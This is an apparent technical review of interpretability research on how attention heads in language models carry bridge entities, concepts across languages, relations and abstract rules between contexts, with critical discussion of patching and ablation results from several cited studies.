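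Another fact-editing experiment gives some support to the idea that moving a fact matters as well as storing it. After Zhao and colleagues changed a fact by updating only the MLPs, GPT-2 Large recalled it in 58.9 per cent of cases but used it in only 26.0 per cent of multi-hop questions. Updating a selected network of heads and MLPs raised these figures to 73.2 and 67.7 per cent. They selected this network by tracing the multi-hop question itself, so the improvement may come as much from choosing relevant MLPs as from including attention.

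Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but between features rather than heads. In the Dallas example, Texas features and "say a capital" features together lead to the answer Austin. The model is clearly computing here rather than copying, because the prompt contains neither Texas nor Austin. But the tracing method doesn't explain why attention reads from particular positions, so the resulting graph doesn't identify a head that carries Texas to the end of the prompt.

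### When an entity has the same representation everywhere

Copying is useful only if later layers can work with the copy. Zhang and colleagues' network learned to combine facts in new ways as its vectors for a bridge entity became interchangeable between contexts. Vectors from facts that the network had also been trained to combine became interchangeable first, and accuracy on new combinations of those facts rose at the same time. Vectors from facts it had been trained on only in isolation became interchangeable later, and accuracy on questions that began with such a fact rose then too.

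Two controls make this more convincing. Replacing the bridge vector with noise reduced accuracy, so the network was using that vector. The researchers also took the activation for the second relation from a question with a different answer, so the network could not succeed by relying on an answer already stored there.

The same study contains the most direct evidence that attention copies a bridge entity after other components have computed it. Its two-hop questions consist of a source entity, a first relation and a second relation, in that order. By layer 5, the network had computed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the second relation to the first in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the lower layers had almost no effect, but blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. So the network computed the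 bridge entity at the first relation, then used attention in the upper layers to copy it to the second, where it found the answer.

Single facts showed the opposite pattern. Blocking attention to the source entity did the most damage in the lower layers and had little effect in the upper three. By then, the answer was already at the final position, and a nearly linear transformation was enough to turn it into output.

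A network's vector for an entity it has inferred can differ greatly from its vector for the same entity named in the text. In the ordinary network, the bridge vector in layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the vector for the same entity's name in layer 1. The similarity was 0.81 in the version that reused its layers, which could also apply the isolated facts much better. By analogy, the "China" that a model infers from "Shanghai" may not resemble the "China" it reads in a prompt. The geography experiments compare only inferred countries, since no prompt names one. A useful test would be whether a donor vector from a one-hop puzzle, such as "France, Paris. China,", works as well as one from a university puzzle.

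### What the Gemma 2 results leave open

The experiments at the final position provide some evidence against relaying. If an MLP at the comma had looked up Switzerland before layer 24, patching that MLP into a city puzzle should have moved the answer towards Bern, but only later MLPs had noticeable effects. An earlier head that delivered the country for (24,30;31) to relay should also have stood out in the search, and few heads did. Neither result is conclusive, because several earlier components might each supply a little of the information about the country without having a strong effect alone. In the company puzzles, one of the influential pairs is (22,2;3), two layers before (24,30;31), so relaying is more plausible there.

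Copying seems the most likely explanation for the country puzzles. It fits what researchers have found about factual recall, and Zhang and colleagues observed a similar process directly, though in a small network trained on artificial facts. But the Gemma 2 results are equally compatible with conversion inside the heads. Deciding between the two would require checking whether cities, universities and landmarks in the same country already share a representation of that country at the source position just before layer 24.

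By layer 35, the country is already at the comma, so the later pair, (35,22;23), could relay what (24,30;31) wrote there or read the source entity again. Patching the Swiss vector into layer 24 of the Birmingham prompt would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the later pair's own output also changes to Switzerland, the later heads depend on the earlier ones. If the later pair still writes "United Kingdom", it probably gets the country from "Birmingham" independently.

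## Does the same concept transfer between languages?

The experiments on Gemma 2 leave open whether bridge heads work the same way in other languages. Translation is a useful way to change the context because it replaces almost every token but mostly preserves the meaning. It also rules out some kinds of copying. If a vector from a prompt about the German word "Buch" leads a model to write the Chinese word for "book", the model can't have copied the spelling.

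This test works like the one for the type-corrected answer, except that the output language replaces the target type. If the concept transfers, the model should express the donor's concept in the recipient's language.

### Changing the language before the word

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this test to single-word translation in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Their prompts give five example translations, such as "computer" to "ordinateur", and then a new word to translate. They measured the probability of the first token of any accepted translation, because a word like "shop" has several French equivalents.

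In the first experiment, the donor prompt translates "book" from German to Italian and the recipient prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time, in Llama 2 7B. This model has 32 layers, which they number from 0. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
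| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian ("libro") |

Up to layer 11, the final position holds nothing specific to the translation, so replacing it doesn't change the output. At about layer 12, it holds the output language. A patch there replaces Chinese with Italian, but later layers still take the word from the French "citron". A few layers later, the final position also holds the word, and the patch replaces both. The model therefore determines the output language before the word. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the stage where a patch changes only the language was weaker, which suggests that these models determine the language and the word at closer to the same time.

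In factual recall, information seems to appear in a different order. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched activations from the final position of English prompts into prompts in other languages. In the multilingual models EuroLLM 9B and XGLM 7.5B, the relation (such as "capital of") appeared first, then the output language and finally the answer. For example, patching a middle-layer state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about France's official language could make the model name the capital in Spanish. The two studies' results look compatible, although Dumas and colleagues call this order the opposite of their own. Every prompt in their experiment has the same relation, translation, and in both studies the output language appears before the content of the answer. The separation between relation and language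 may also depend on the architecture. In mT5, which uses separate networks to process the prompt and generate the answer, Fierro and colleagues found that both appeared at about the same depth.

### One concept, or one for each language?

Dumas and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. In the first, the model represents the concept and the language separately. It extracts the concept of a lemon from the French word, then uses the same process to express it in Chinese as it would for a concept from any other language. In the second, the model always mixes a concept with its language, so it has separate French and Chinese versions of "lemon" and needs a separate translation step for each pair of languages.

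Under both explanations, a patch at the word itself should change what the model translates. Dumas and colleagues copied the donor's residual stream at the word's last token, from a chosen layer through the final layer. As expected, the model wrote "book" in Chinese if the patch started no later than about layer 15. After that layer, information about the word had already reached the final position.

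To decide between the explanations, they averaged the states for the same concept over several pairs of languages. Suppose that donor i's state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l_i. The average over k donors is then

(1/k) Σ_i (c + l_i) = c + (1/k) Σ_i l_i

Averaging across languages leaves the concept part unchanged and blends only the language parts. If the model always mixed concept and language, the average would be a blend of a German "book", a Dutch "book" and so on. That blend might not correspond to any concept, and no translation step would apply to it, so the model should do worse.

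Averaging over five donor prompts, each with a different pair of languages, gave "book" in Chinese a higher probability than using a single donor. The same happened in the other models that Dumas and colleagues tested, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was specially trained to be multilingual. Averaging over five sets of worked examples for the same German-Italian pair brought no improvement, so the gain came from varying the languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the average to a majority vote, in which the other languages can correct a word that the model represents badly in one of them.

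One of the five donors translated *from* Chinese, the language in which the recipient had to answer. The average therefore included a state formed from the word the model had to produce, and this may have contributed to the gain.

In a follow-up, *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) closed the gap by leaving English and both of the recipient prompt's languages out of the average they patched in. They tested EuroLLM 1.7B at 26 points in its training, using 256 pairs of nouns with human translations, and checked whole words instead of first tokens. For most pairs of languages, the model translated the patched concept at least as accurately as it translated the same word without a patch, and this was already true early in training.

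Körner and colleagues also read through the answers and found cases where the patch raised accuracy by removing an ambiguity or discouraging copying. These cases make the improvement less impressive, because they don't mean that the average is a clearer representation of the concept. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model translated it as "avocado". With the average, it gave the expected answer, "attorney", because the other languages use different words for the two meanings. The model also left the French "tour" unchanged without a patch but translated it as "tower" with one. The gains were largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. For the rarest words, patching made translations from French and Spanish into English worse.

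The success of the average is still good evidence that several languages share much of the representation. A smaller part could still depend on the word and the language together, because averaging over many languages would cancel most of that part and let the test succeed anyway. Dumas and colleagues leave this possibility open. They tested only simple nouns, mostly for things that can be drawn, and no words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

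### Using the model to describe its own activations

To test whether these representations are useful beyond translation, Dumas and colleagues patched their averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition. The prompts included examples that pair a word with its definition, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin". Llama 2 7B wrote definitions of the donor's concept that were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or closer. The results were similar whether the donor prompts had asked for translations or definitions, so the concept transferred between tasks as well as languages. Gemma-2-2B showed the same trend.

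This is a form of Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Liu, Liu and colleagues used to find when bridge entities appear. Dumas and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which uses a list of repeated items such as "king king" to prompt the model to repeat whatever the activation represents. This version recovered the donor's word from layer 16 onwards, in agreement with the patching results.

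Patchscopes needs no separately trained probe, because the model's own later layers do the decoding. But these layers can add information. If an activation represented only Sydney, the model might describe it as "a city in Australia", and a search for the word "Australia" would wrongly count this as evidence that the activation represented Australia. A description is therefore better evidence when the model could not easily have inferred it while writing. This matters especially for bridge concepts, which are by definition closely associated with something in the prompt.

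### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

These experiments patch the whole residual stream, so they don't identify the heads that move a word's meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Previously known induction heads continue a repeated text by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Feucht and colleagues call these token induction heads, and proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They took the idea from psychologists' accounts of reading. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests he could still reach a word's meaning but not its letters.

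To score the heads, they used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", a bird, which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The procedure was as follows:

1. Write a list of random tokens followed by "waxwing". On a new line, repeat the random tokens and add "w".
2. Make an altered prompt by replacing everything on the first line with other random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
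3. Run the altered prompt, but give one head the output it had in the intact prompt at the last random token, just before the second "w".
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" at the next position.

If c₂ is the second token of the word, the concept copying score of a head is the average over 1,024 words and names of

P(c₂ with the patch) − P(c₂ without the patch)

The next token at the patched position is "w". A head that copied only this token would not make "ax" more likely, so a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries the whole word. For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

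Single heads had tiny effects on this measure. The best concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the second best. The evidence for two kinds of head therefore depends more on their other differences, such as which tokens they attend to. When copying "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token, "window", while concept heads attend to its last, "ane", where models tend to collect the meaning of a word.

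The other difference is what happens without them. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words, each followed by a second list containing their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. In Llama 2 7B, this had the following effects:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
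| Copies of nonsense tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copies of English words | Little change | Little change |

Each kind of head is needed for a task that doesn't need the other, which is hard to explain if one kind matters more in general. Models can still copy English words after either ablation because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it had been copying word for word, and Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

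The two routes were less distinct in OLMo 2 7B, where ablating concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense, and in Pythia 6.9B, where ablating token heads damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that the model was trained on far less text than the others, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated.

Their patching test across languages is the closest to the experiments on Gemma 2, because it replaces the outputs of chosen heads at the final position. The donor prompt translates a word from Spanish to Italian, and the recipient prompt translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When the donor's word was "child", the patched model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the outputs of the concept heads had changed the word but not the output language.

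Feucht and colleagues' patch worked best with about 80 heads, or 8 per cent of those in Llama 2 7B, whereas Hong and colleagues changed many answers with only two. The meaning of a word may be spread over more heads than the identity of a country, or the score may be poor at identifying the few heads that matter. Feucht and colleagues also repeated the patch for every generated token, which gave the donor's word more than one chance to influence the answer.

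They then patched a different group, called function-vector heads, whose outputs specify which task to perform. When these were patched from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model answered in English but still translated the word from the German-to-Russian prompt. This division of roles resembles the one in Gemma 2, where bridge heads supply the country and output-type heads determine whether the answer is a capital or a calling code. The division isn't complete, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score.

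Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division for whole sentences in models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families. Some heads mattered for writing in the right language and others for preserving the meaning. In a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, the top 5 per cent of each kind overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one). Adding the average outputs of about 1 per cent of the heads from each group made the model translate without being told to.

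The vectors for preserving meaning also worked when they came from another pair of languages, except for languages that the model handles badly, such as Wolof. But Lasnier and colleagues averaged these vectors over many sentences, so the vectors can't contain the meaning of any particular sentence. They transfer the task of translating faithfully. The patches of Feucht and colleagues transfer a particular word, such as "child", but the donor prompt already contains that word in Spanish. Neither experiment tests a concept that the model has to infer.

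### Two-hop questions in five languages

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied inferred concepts in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a question about the capital of Stephen Harper's country of citizenship, for example, the bridge concept is Canada and the answer is Ottawa.

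They kept a question only if the model could correctly state each of the two facts separately in the question's language. The model also had to fail when they left out either the person or the first relation, because a correct answer would then suggest a shortcut. These checks are stricter than those for the geography puzzles, but Llama still correctly answered only 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 questions in English.

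To find important heads, Kim and colleagues used a method from *Focusing on Language* (2025), a study of heads that matter for particular languages. It multiplies a head's output by a number m, which is normally 1, and calculates how sharply the model's error L would change if m changed slightly:

I = |∂L/∂m| at m = 1

They calculated this for three kinds of question. The first-hop question (FH) asks for Harper's country, the two-hop question (TH) asks for the capital of that country without naming it, and the second-hop question (SH) asks for the capital of Canada. After putting the three results on a common scale, written z, they combined them:

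score = z(I_FH) + z(I_TH) − z(I_SH)

A head should score highly if it matters when the model has to work out Canada but not when the question names Canada. But the two-hop term alone ranked the heads almost the same way as the full score (a correlation of 0.962), probably because the other two terms both come from simple one-hop questions and nearly cancel. These terms do narrow the selection, but a high score may mostly mean that a head is important for answering two-hop questions, regardless of what it contributes.

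Each model has 5,120 heads. Kim and colleagues took the top 10 per cent in Llama and 13 per cent in Qwen for each language, and kept the heads that appeared in all five lists. This gave 191 candidates in Llama and 175 in Qwen. They then ablated the candidates one at a time and kept those whose removal made the right answer less likely, which left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Most of the questions contain English names, which might have made the languages look more alike, but about 70 per cent of the candidates reappeared when they translated the names.

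The language-specific heads for each language other than English are the top 4 per cent of those left after removing the general candidates. The general and specific sets therefore cannot overlap, whatever happens inside the model. The paper describes the specific sets as almost mutually exclusive, with average Jaccard indices of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. But the small size of the sets and the removal of heads that matter in all five languages make low overlap more likely. Llama has 8 heads for Korean and 31 for Japanese, and their index of 0.054 means that they share two. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 0.05 heads on average. In Qwen, the Korean and Chinese sets share about 11 heads, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. This suggests that some pairs of languages use partly the same heads.

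Kim and colleagues counted a head as language-specific only if it also passed a Patchscopes check, which they didn't apply to the general heads. They inserted an activation into a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and looked for the bridge concept in the text that followed. The activation was the whole layer's state, not the head's output, so the check can't distinguish a head from the other 63 in its layer.

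One success in five trials was enough to pass. In one accepted case, the question was who founded the developer of Windows Update, and the model wrote about a Samsung computer with Windows XP, made by Microsoft. The bridge concept is Microsoft, but the model could have reached it from "Windows" while writing. Requiring three successes reduced the Korean set from 87 heads to 49 in Qwen and from 8 to 1 in Llama, and left no heads in Llama's Chinese and Spanish sets.

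### Removing and amplifying the general heads

Kim and colleagues tested the general heads together in two ways. First, they took questions that the model normally answers correctly, replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and measured the rise in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right answer. A rise of 1 divides that answer's probability by about 2.7. For comparison, they did the same to random sets of as many heads from the same layers.

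In the second test, they doubled the outputs of the general heads on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in the other language. The last column of the table gives the share of these questions that the model then answered correctly in the other language.

| Model | Language | Rise in NLL without general heads | Rise without random heads | Failures rescued by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
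| Llama | Korean | 2.07 | 0.053 | 41.0% |
| Llama | Chinese | 1.98 | 0.048 | 51.5% |
| Llama | Japanese | 1.68 | 0.040 | 51.7% |
| Llama | Spanish | 1.87 | 0.042 | 36.9% |
| Qwen | Korean | 1.15 | 0.014 | 23.0% |
| Qwen | Chinese | 1.02 | 0.020 | 31.7% |
| Qwen | Japanese | 0.92 | 0.012 | 12.0% |
| Qwen | Spanish | 0.84 | 0.009 | 34.8% |

The ablation reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 8 for Korean in Llama, the largest effect, and about 2.3 for Spanish in Qwen, the smallest. These figures are more informative than the ratio of each effect to that of removing random heads. That ratio is a misleading measure of importance because it was lowest for Korean in Llama (39) and highest for Spanish in Qwen (89).

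So the models need these heads. But Kim and colleagues selected them partly because removing each one did harm, so we should expect removing them together to have a substantial effect. They also measured this joint effect only on two-hop questions. If performance on one-hop questions fell just as much, the heads might do something that any question requires, such as reading the person's name.

Doubling the general heads rescued, on average, 45.3 per cent of the failures in Llama and 25.3 per cent in Qwen. Doubling random heads rescued 10.2 and 5.4 per cent, so some of the rescues come from disturbing the model in almost any way, but the general heads rescued more than four times as many. Doubling the language-specific heads had a smaller effect. It rescued 4.8 to 10.1 per cent of all failures in a given language in Llama and 7.9 to 17.2 per cent in Qwen, compared with at most 4 per cent for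 random heads.

With the general heads doubled, Llama also failed about one in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen failed a slightly larger share. On a set with equal numbers of previously correct and incorrect answers, accuracy rose from 50 to 67 per cent in Llama and to 58.3 per cent in Qwen. Scores on a general knowledge test in English hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model often has the knowledge it needs but gives too little weight to the heads that pass on the bridge concept. The rescues support the first claim, since the model had already answered both hops separately, but the second is less certain. The lengths of the general heads' outputs on successes and failures were within about 1 per cent of each other, so the heads don't write more weakly when the model fails. They may write in a slightly wrong direction, or other components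 may compete with them more strongly, and doubling could help in either case.

Neither ablation nor doubling shows that the heads carry the concept of Canada in a form that works in another language. Ablation removes a head's contribution, and doubling strengthens what the head already writes in that prompt. Kim and colleagues copied activations between languages at an earlier stage, but they patched whole attention and MLP blocks to see which layers mattered, and never swapped the outputs of the selected heads.

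A cross-language version of the Gemma 2 experiment would test whether the general heads carry the bridge concept across languages. The donor could be the English question about the capital of Harper's country, and the recipient could be a Korean question about the currency of a Russian citizen's country. If they do, patching the heads' outputs from the donor into the recipient should change the answer from the rouble to the Canadian dollar, written in Korean.

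## Do heads also carry relations and rules between contexts?

A model must also work out what to do with concepts such as Canada and "book". To complete "hot, cold. big, small. clean," with "dirty", for example, it needs the relation "opposite of", which the prompt never states. Some heads carry relations from one prompt to another, but the evidence is less clear-cut than for countries. The heads that most strongly make a model apply a relation are mostly different from those that represent the relation the same way in every format.

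### Task vectors and function vectors

Two groups reported in October 2023 that a single vector can replace a prompt's worked examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) takes this vector from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a task vector as an internal state that forms while the model reads worked examples and that, when inserted into a prompt without examples, makes the model perform the task. The new prompt asks about a different item, so the vector can't already contain the answer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data also form task vectors.

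The other group, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to particular attention heads. They scored each head as follows:

1. Average the output of head h at the final position over many prompts for a task t, such as giving antonyms. Call this average ā_h(t).
2. Shuffle the answers within a prompt, so that "hot" may come with "small" and no relation links the pairs.
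3. Run the shuffled prompt p with the head's output replaced by ā_h(t), and measure how much the probability of the right answer y rises.
4. Average this rise over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over all tasks.

In symbols, the rise for one prompt is

effect(h, p) = P(y | p, with head h set to ā_h(t)) − P(y | p)

and the head's average indirect effect (AIE) is

AIE(h) = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/N_t) Σ_p effect(h, p)

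where T is the set of tasks and N_t is the number of shuffled prompts for task t. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, the set A:

v(t) = Σ_{h in A} ā_h(t)

Later work uses the same score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, average it over 37 tasks.

The output-type heads in Gemma 2 write nearly the same vector whether or not the answers are shuffled, so restoring their normal output in this test would change little. A head with a high AIE therefore probably contributes something about how the items relate to their answers. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors often favour words from the task's range of possible answers, but that this information alone isn't enough to rebuild a working vector.

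Todd and colleagues built their function vectors for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 10 of its 448 heads. They tested six tasks, using only items that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent of these items correctly, and adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence such as "The word 'x', means", it produced the antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector and 55.2 per cent of the time with it.

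### The same relation in three formats

These results suggested that function vectors are abstract representations of relations. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, using their seven relations and three question formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

One study built function vectors from the heads with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) across all three question formats, and concept vectors from the heads whose outputs group most clearly by relation under representational similarity analysis. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even for different relations. But function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

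A function vector seems to represent a relation together with the question format, something like "opposite of, in a multiple-choice question". The function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice questions asked for a word, so the need to answer with a letter doesn't explain the grouping. The choice of heads doesn't explain it either, because three heads ranked in the top ten for each format separately, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same relation.

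The strongest heads of each kind were almost entirely different. The table gives the number of heads that appear in both rankings. The chance figures are the average overlap between two random sets of the same size.

| Model | Shared in top 20 | By chance | Shared in top 100 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0.4 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 0.5 | 39 | 13 |
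| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 | 0.1 | 13 | 2 |

The top 100 heads of each kind overlap three to seven times as much as random sets would, so the two kinds are not completely separate. Some of this excess overlap may arise because both kinds are most common in the same layers.

Patching within a single format might favour heads that depend on that format. To check this in Llama 3.1 70B, Opiełka and colleagues patched average outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another, in all six combinations. Each time, the five strongest heads included one to four of the top five function-vector heads and none of the top five concept heads.

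We can learn little from the two of the six combinations in which the recipient was a multiple-choice prompt, because even the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02. When patching went from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the best head raised it by 0.23. So function-vector heads can carry a relation into another format even though the vectors from the two formats point in very different directions.

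### Strong vectors and consistent vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also added the two kinds of vector to prompts with conflicting examples. A prompt might give three pairs of English antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with French. The researchers added a vector for "antonym", built from prompts in one of the three formats, and recorded which tokens became more likely and by how many percentage points.

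| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" up 56 | "sweet" up 49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" up 31 and "dou" up 27, which begin French antonyms | "sweet" up 54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket up 53 | "sweet" up 35 |

The function vector had a larger effect than the concept vector when the formats matched. When the formats differed, it also shifted the model's output toward the language or punctuation of the prompts it came from. In all four models, concept vectors from different formats had more similar effects on the model's predictions than function vectors from different formats did.

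In another version, the conflicting examples were Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations. A concept vector from English antonym prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely, such as "muerto" (dead) after "vivo" (alive). This resembles a type-corrected answer, because the vector supplied the relation and the recipient prompt determined the language.

However, concept vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation that is already present but not to introduce one. The researchers multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15 to get the best results, which takes the model far from its normal states.

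### Why there might be two sets of heads

One explanation that Opiełka and colleagues offer is that concept heads recognise the relation and function-vector heads make the model act on it. This would fit the finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate features for text about capitals and for being about to name one. Alternatively, concept heads may belong to a backup route that runs in parallel and normally has little influence. The two sets of heads are at similar depths, which slightly favours parallel routes but doesn't rule out an exchange of information between them. A more informative test would be to remove the concept heads and examine the output of the function-vector heads. If the concept heads recognise the relation first, that output should no longer carry it.

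A larger study has since removed both kinds of head, though on a different task and without that check. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, sequences of words or symbols to complete that followed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They mainly wanted to compare heads with recordings of human brain activity, but they also ranked all heads by AIE and by how clearly their outputs grouped by pattern. They then set the heads' outputs to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

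Removing function-vector heads lowered performance by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, with the largest gap at 12.5 per cent of all heads removed. For concept heads, the largest gap was 20.7 points, at 19.5 per cent. Removing heads by either ranking lowered performance more than random removal in all 17 models, so the two kinds of head differ in degree here.

This is consistent with the earlier patching results, because a model may need a group of heads even if restoring any one of them isn't enough to bring back a relation. The figure for concept heads may overstate their importance. In Llama 3.1 70B, 19.5 per cent is about a thousand heads, and a set that large could include many function-vector heads. Pinier and colleagues matched the random heads by number but not by layer, so part of the damage may come from removing heads in layers that matter more.

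Removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the task from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads in every trial. This suggests that representing a pattern and using it to answer are at least partly separate.

### Rules for arbitrary words

Consider this prompt:

lamp, river, lamp. stone, cloud, stone. apple, chair,

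The answer is "apple", because the third word in each group repeats the first. This rule is called ABA, and the rule in which the third word repeats the second is ABB. Memorised associations can't help, because the words are arbitrary. Llama 3 70B nevertheless answers 95 per cent of such prompts correctly after two examples. As Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, three kinds of head do most of the work:

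| Kind of head | Layers | Where it writes | Where it reads | What its output mainly holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third word of each example | The earlier word that matches it | That word's role, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | Final position | Third words of the examples | The role that comes next |
| Retrieval | Late | Final position | The word with that role in the last group | The word itself |

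In the prompt above, abstraction heads mark the second "lamp" as an A because it matches the first word of its group. Induction heads use the roles of "lamp" and "stone" to predict another A. Retrieval heads then find the A in the last group and supply "apple".

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

Recipient: lamp, river, lamp. apple, chair,

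Donor: river, lamp, lamp. chair, apple,

The recipient follows ABA and the donor follows ABB, but the right answer to both is "apple". If a patch transfers only the role, the recipient should switch to ABB and answer "chair". That is not the right answer to either prompt, so, as with the type-corrected answer, copying the donor's answer would not produce it. The researchers patched abstraction heads at the third word of the examples, which is "lamp" in both prompts, and induction heads at the final position. They used a different pair of prompts to find the retrieval heads, in which both prompts follow the same rule but the last two words swap places.

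The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads grouped mainly by role, though they kept some information about the particular words. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads had been removed.

A head's score for symbolic induction was also strongly correlated with its AIE (r = 0.82), so on this task function-vector heads are largely the same as the heads that carry an abstract role. Yang and colleagues changed only the words and roles, not the format, so this result need not conflict with the split that Opiełka and colleagues found. Function vectors for word relations also group by relation within a single format. Both results are consistent with heads that mostly ignore the particular words but still depend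 on the format.

### From ten examples to one

With only one example, smaller models often fail to follow these rules. Gemma 2 2B follows ABA 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found that the extra examples mostly strengthen the same heads rather than involve new ones. Many of the same heads were among the strongest from one example to ten, and their effects grew by up to eight times. The ranking of heads was less stable in Qwen 3 4B.

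Wessel then patched the outputs of all three kinds of head from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts. Gemma's accuracy rose from 17 to 88 per cent for ABA and from 57 to 93 per cent for ABB. Patching the same number of other heads did not improve accuracy.

But these donors shared their words with the recipients, so the retrieval heads may have transferred the donor's finished answer. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy on ABA to 67 per cent. Wessel argues that inserting the answer would have raised accuracy to 99 per cent, the level reached with ten examples, but an inserted answer could be too weak to determine the output every time.

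A stricter test used donors that followed the same rule but shared no words with the recipient, and patched only the induction heads. The table gives the percentage accuracy on ABA with one example.

| Model | No patch | Donor with the same words | Donor with different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 |

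In Llama, changing the words made no difference, so the induction heads must carry the rule itself. About 69 per cent of the improvement remained in Gemma and about 52 per cent in Qwen, so the heads in these two models probably carry a mixture of the rule and something specific to the words.

The rule can transfer to a prompt that has no examples to show which of the two rules applies. When Wessel patched Gemma's induction heads with activations from an ABA donor prompt that used different words, accuracy on ABA rose from 1 to 23 per cent. It rose to 31 per cent when the donor used the same words.

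A function vector had a much larger effect when Wessel multiplied it by 25. Adding the amplified vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy on ABA from 1 to 86 per cent, compared with only 2 per cent at its normal strength. With the amplified vector, disabling nine retrieval heads left only 13 per cent, while disabling the seven induction heads left 65 per cent. This suggests that the amplified vector can replace much of what the induction heads contribute but depends on later heads to turn the rule into a word.

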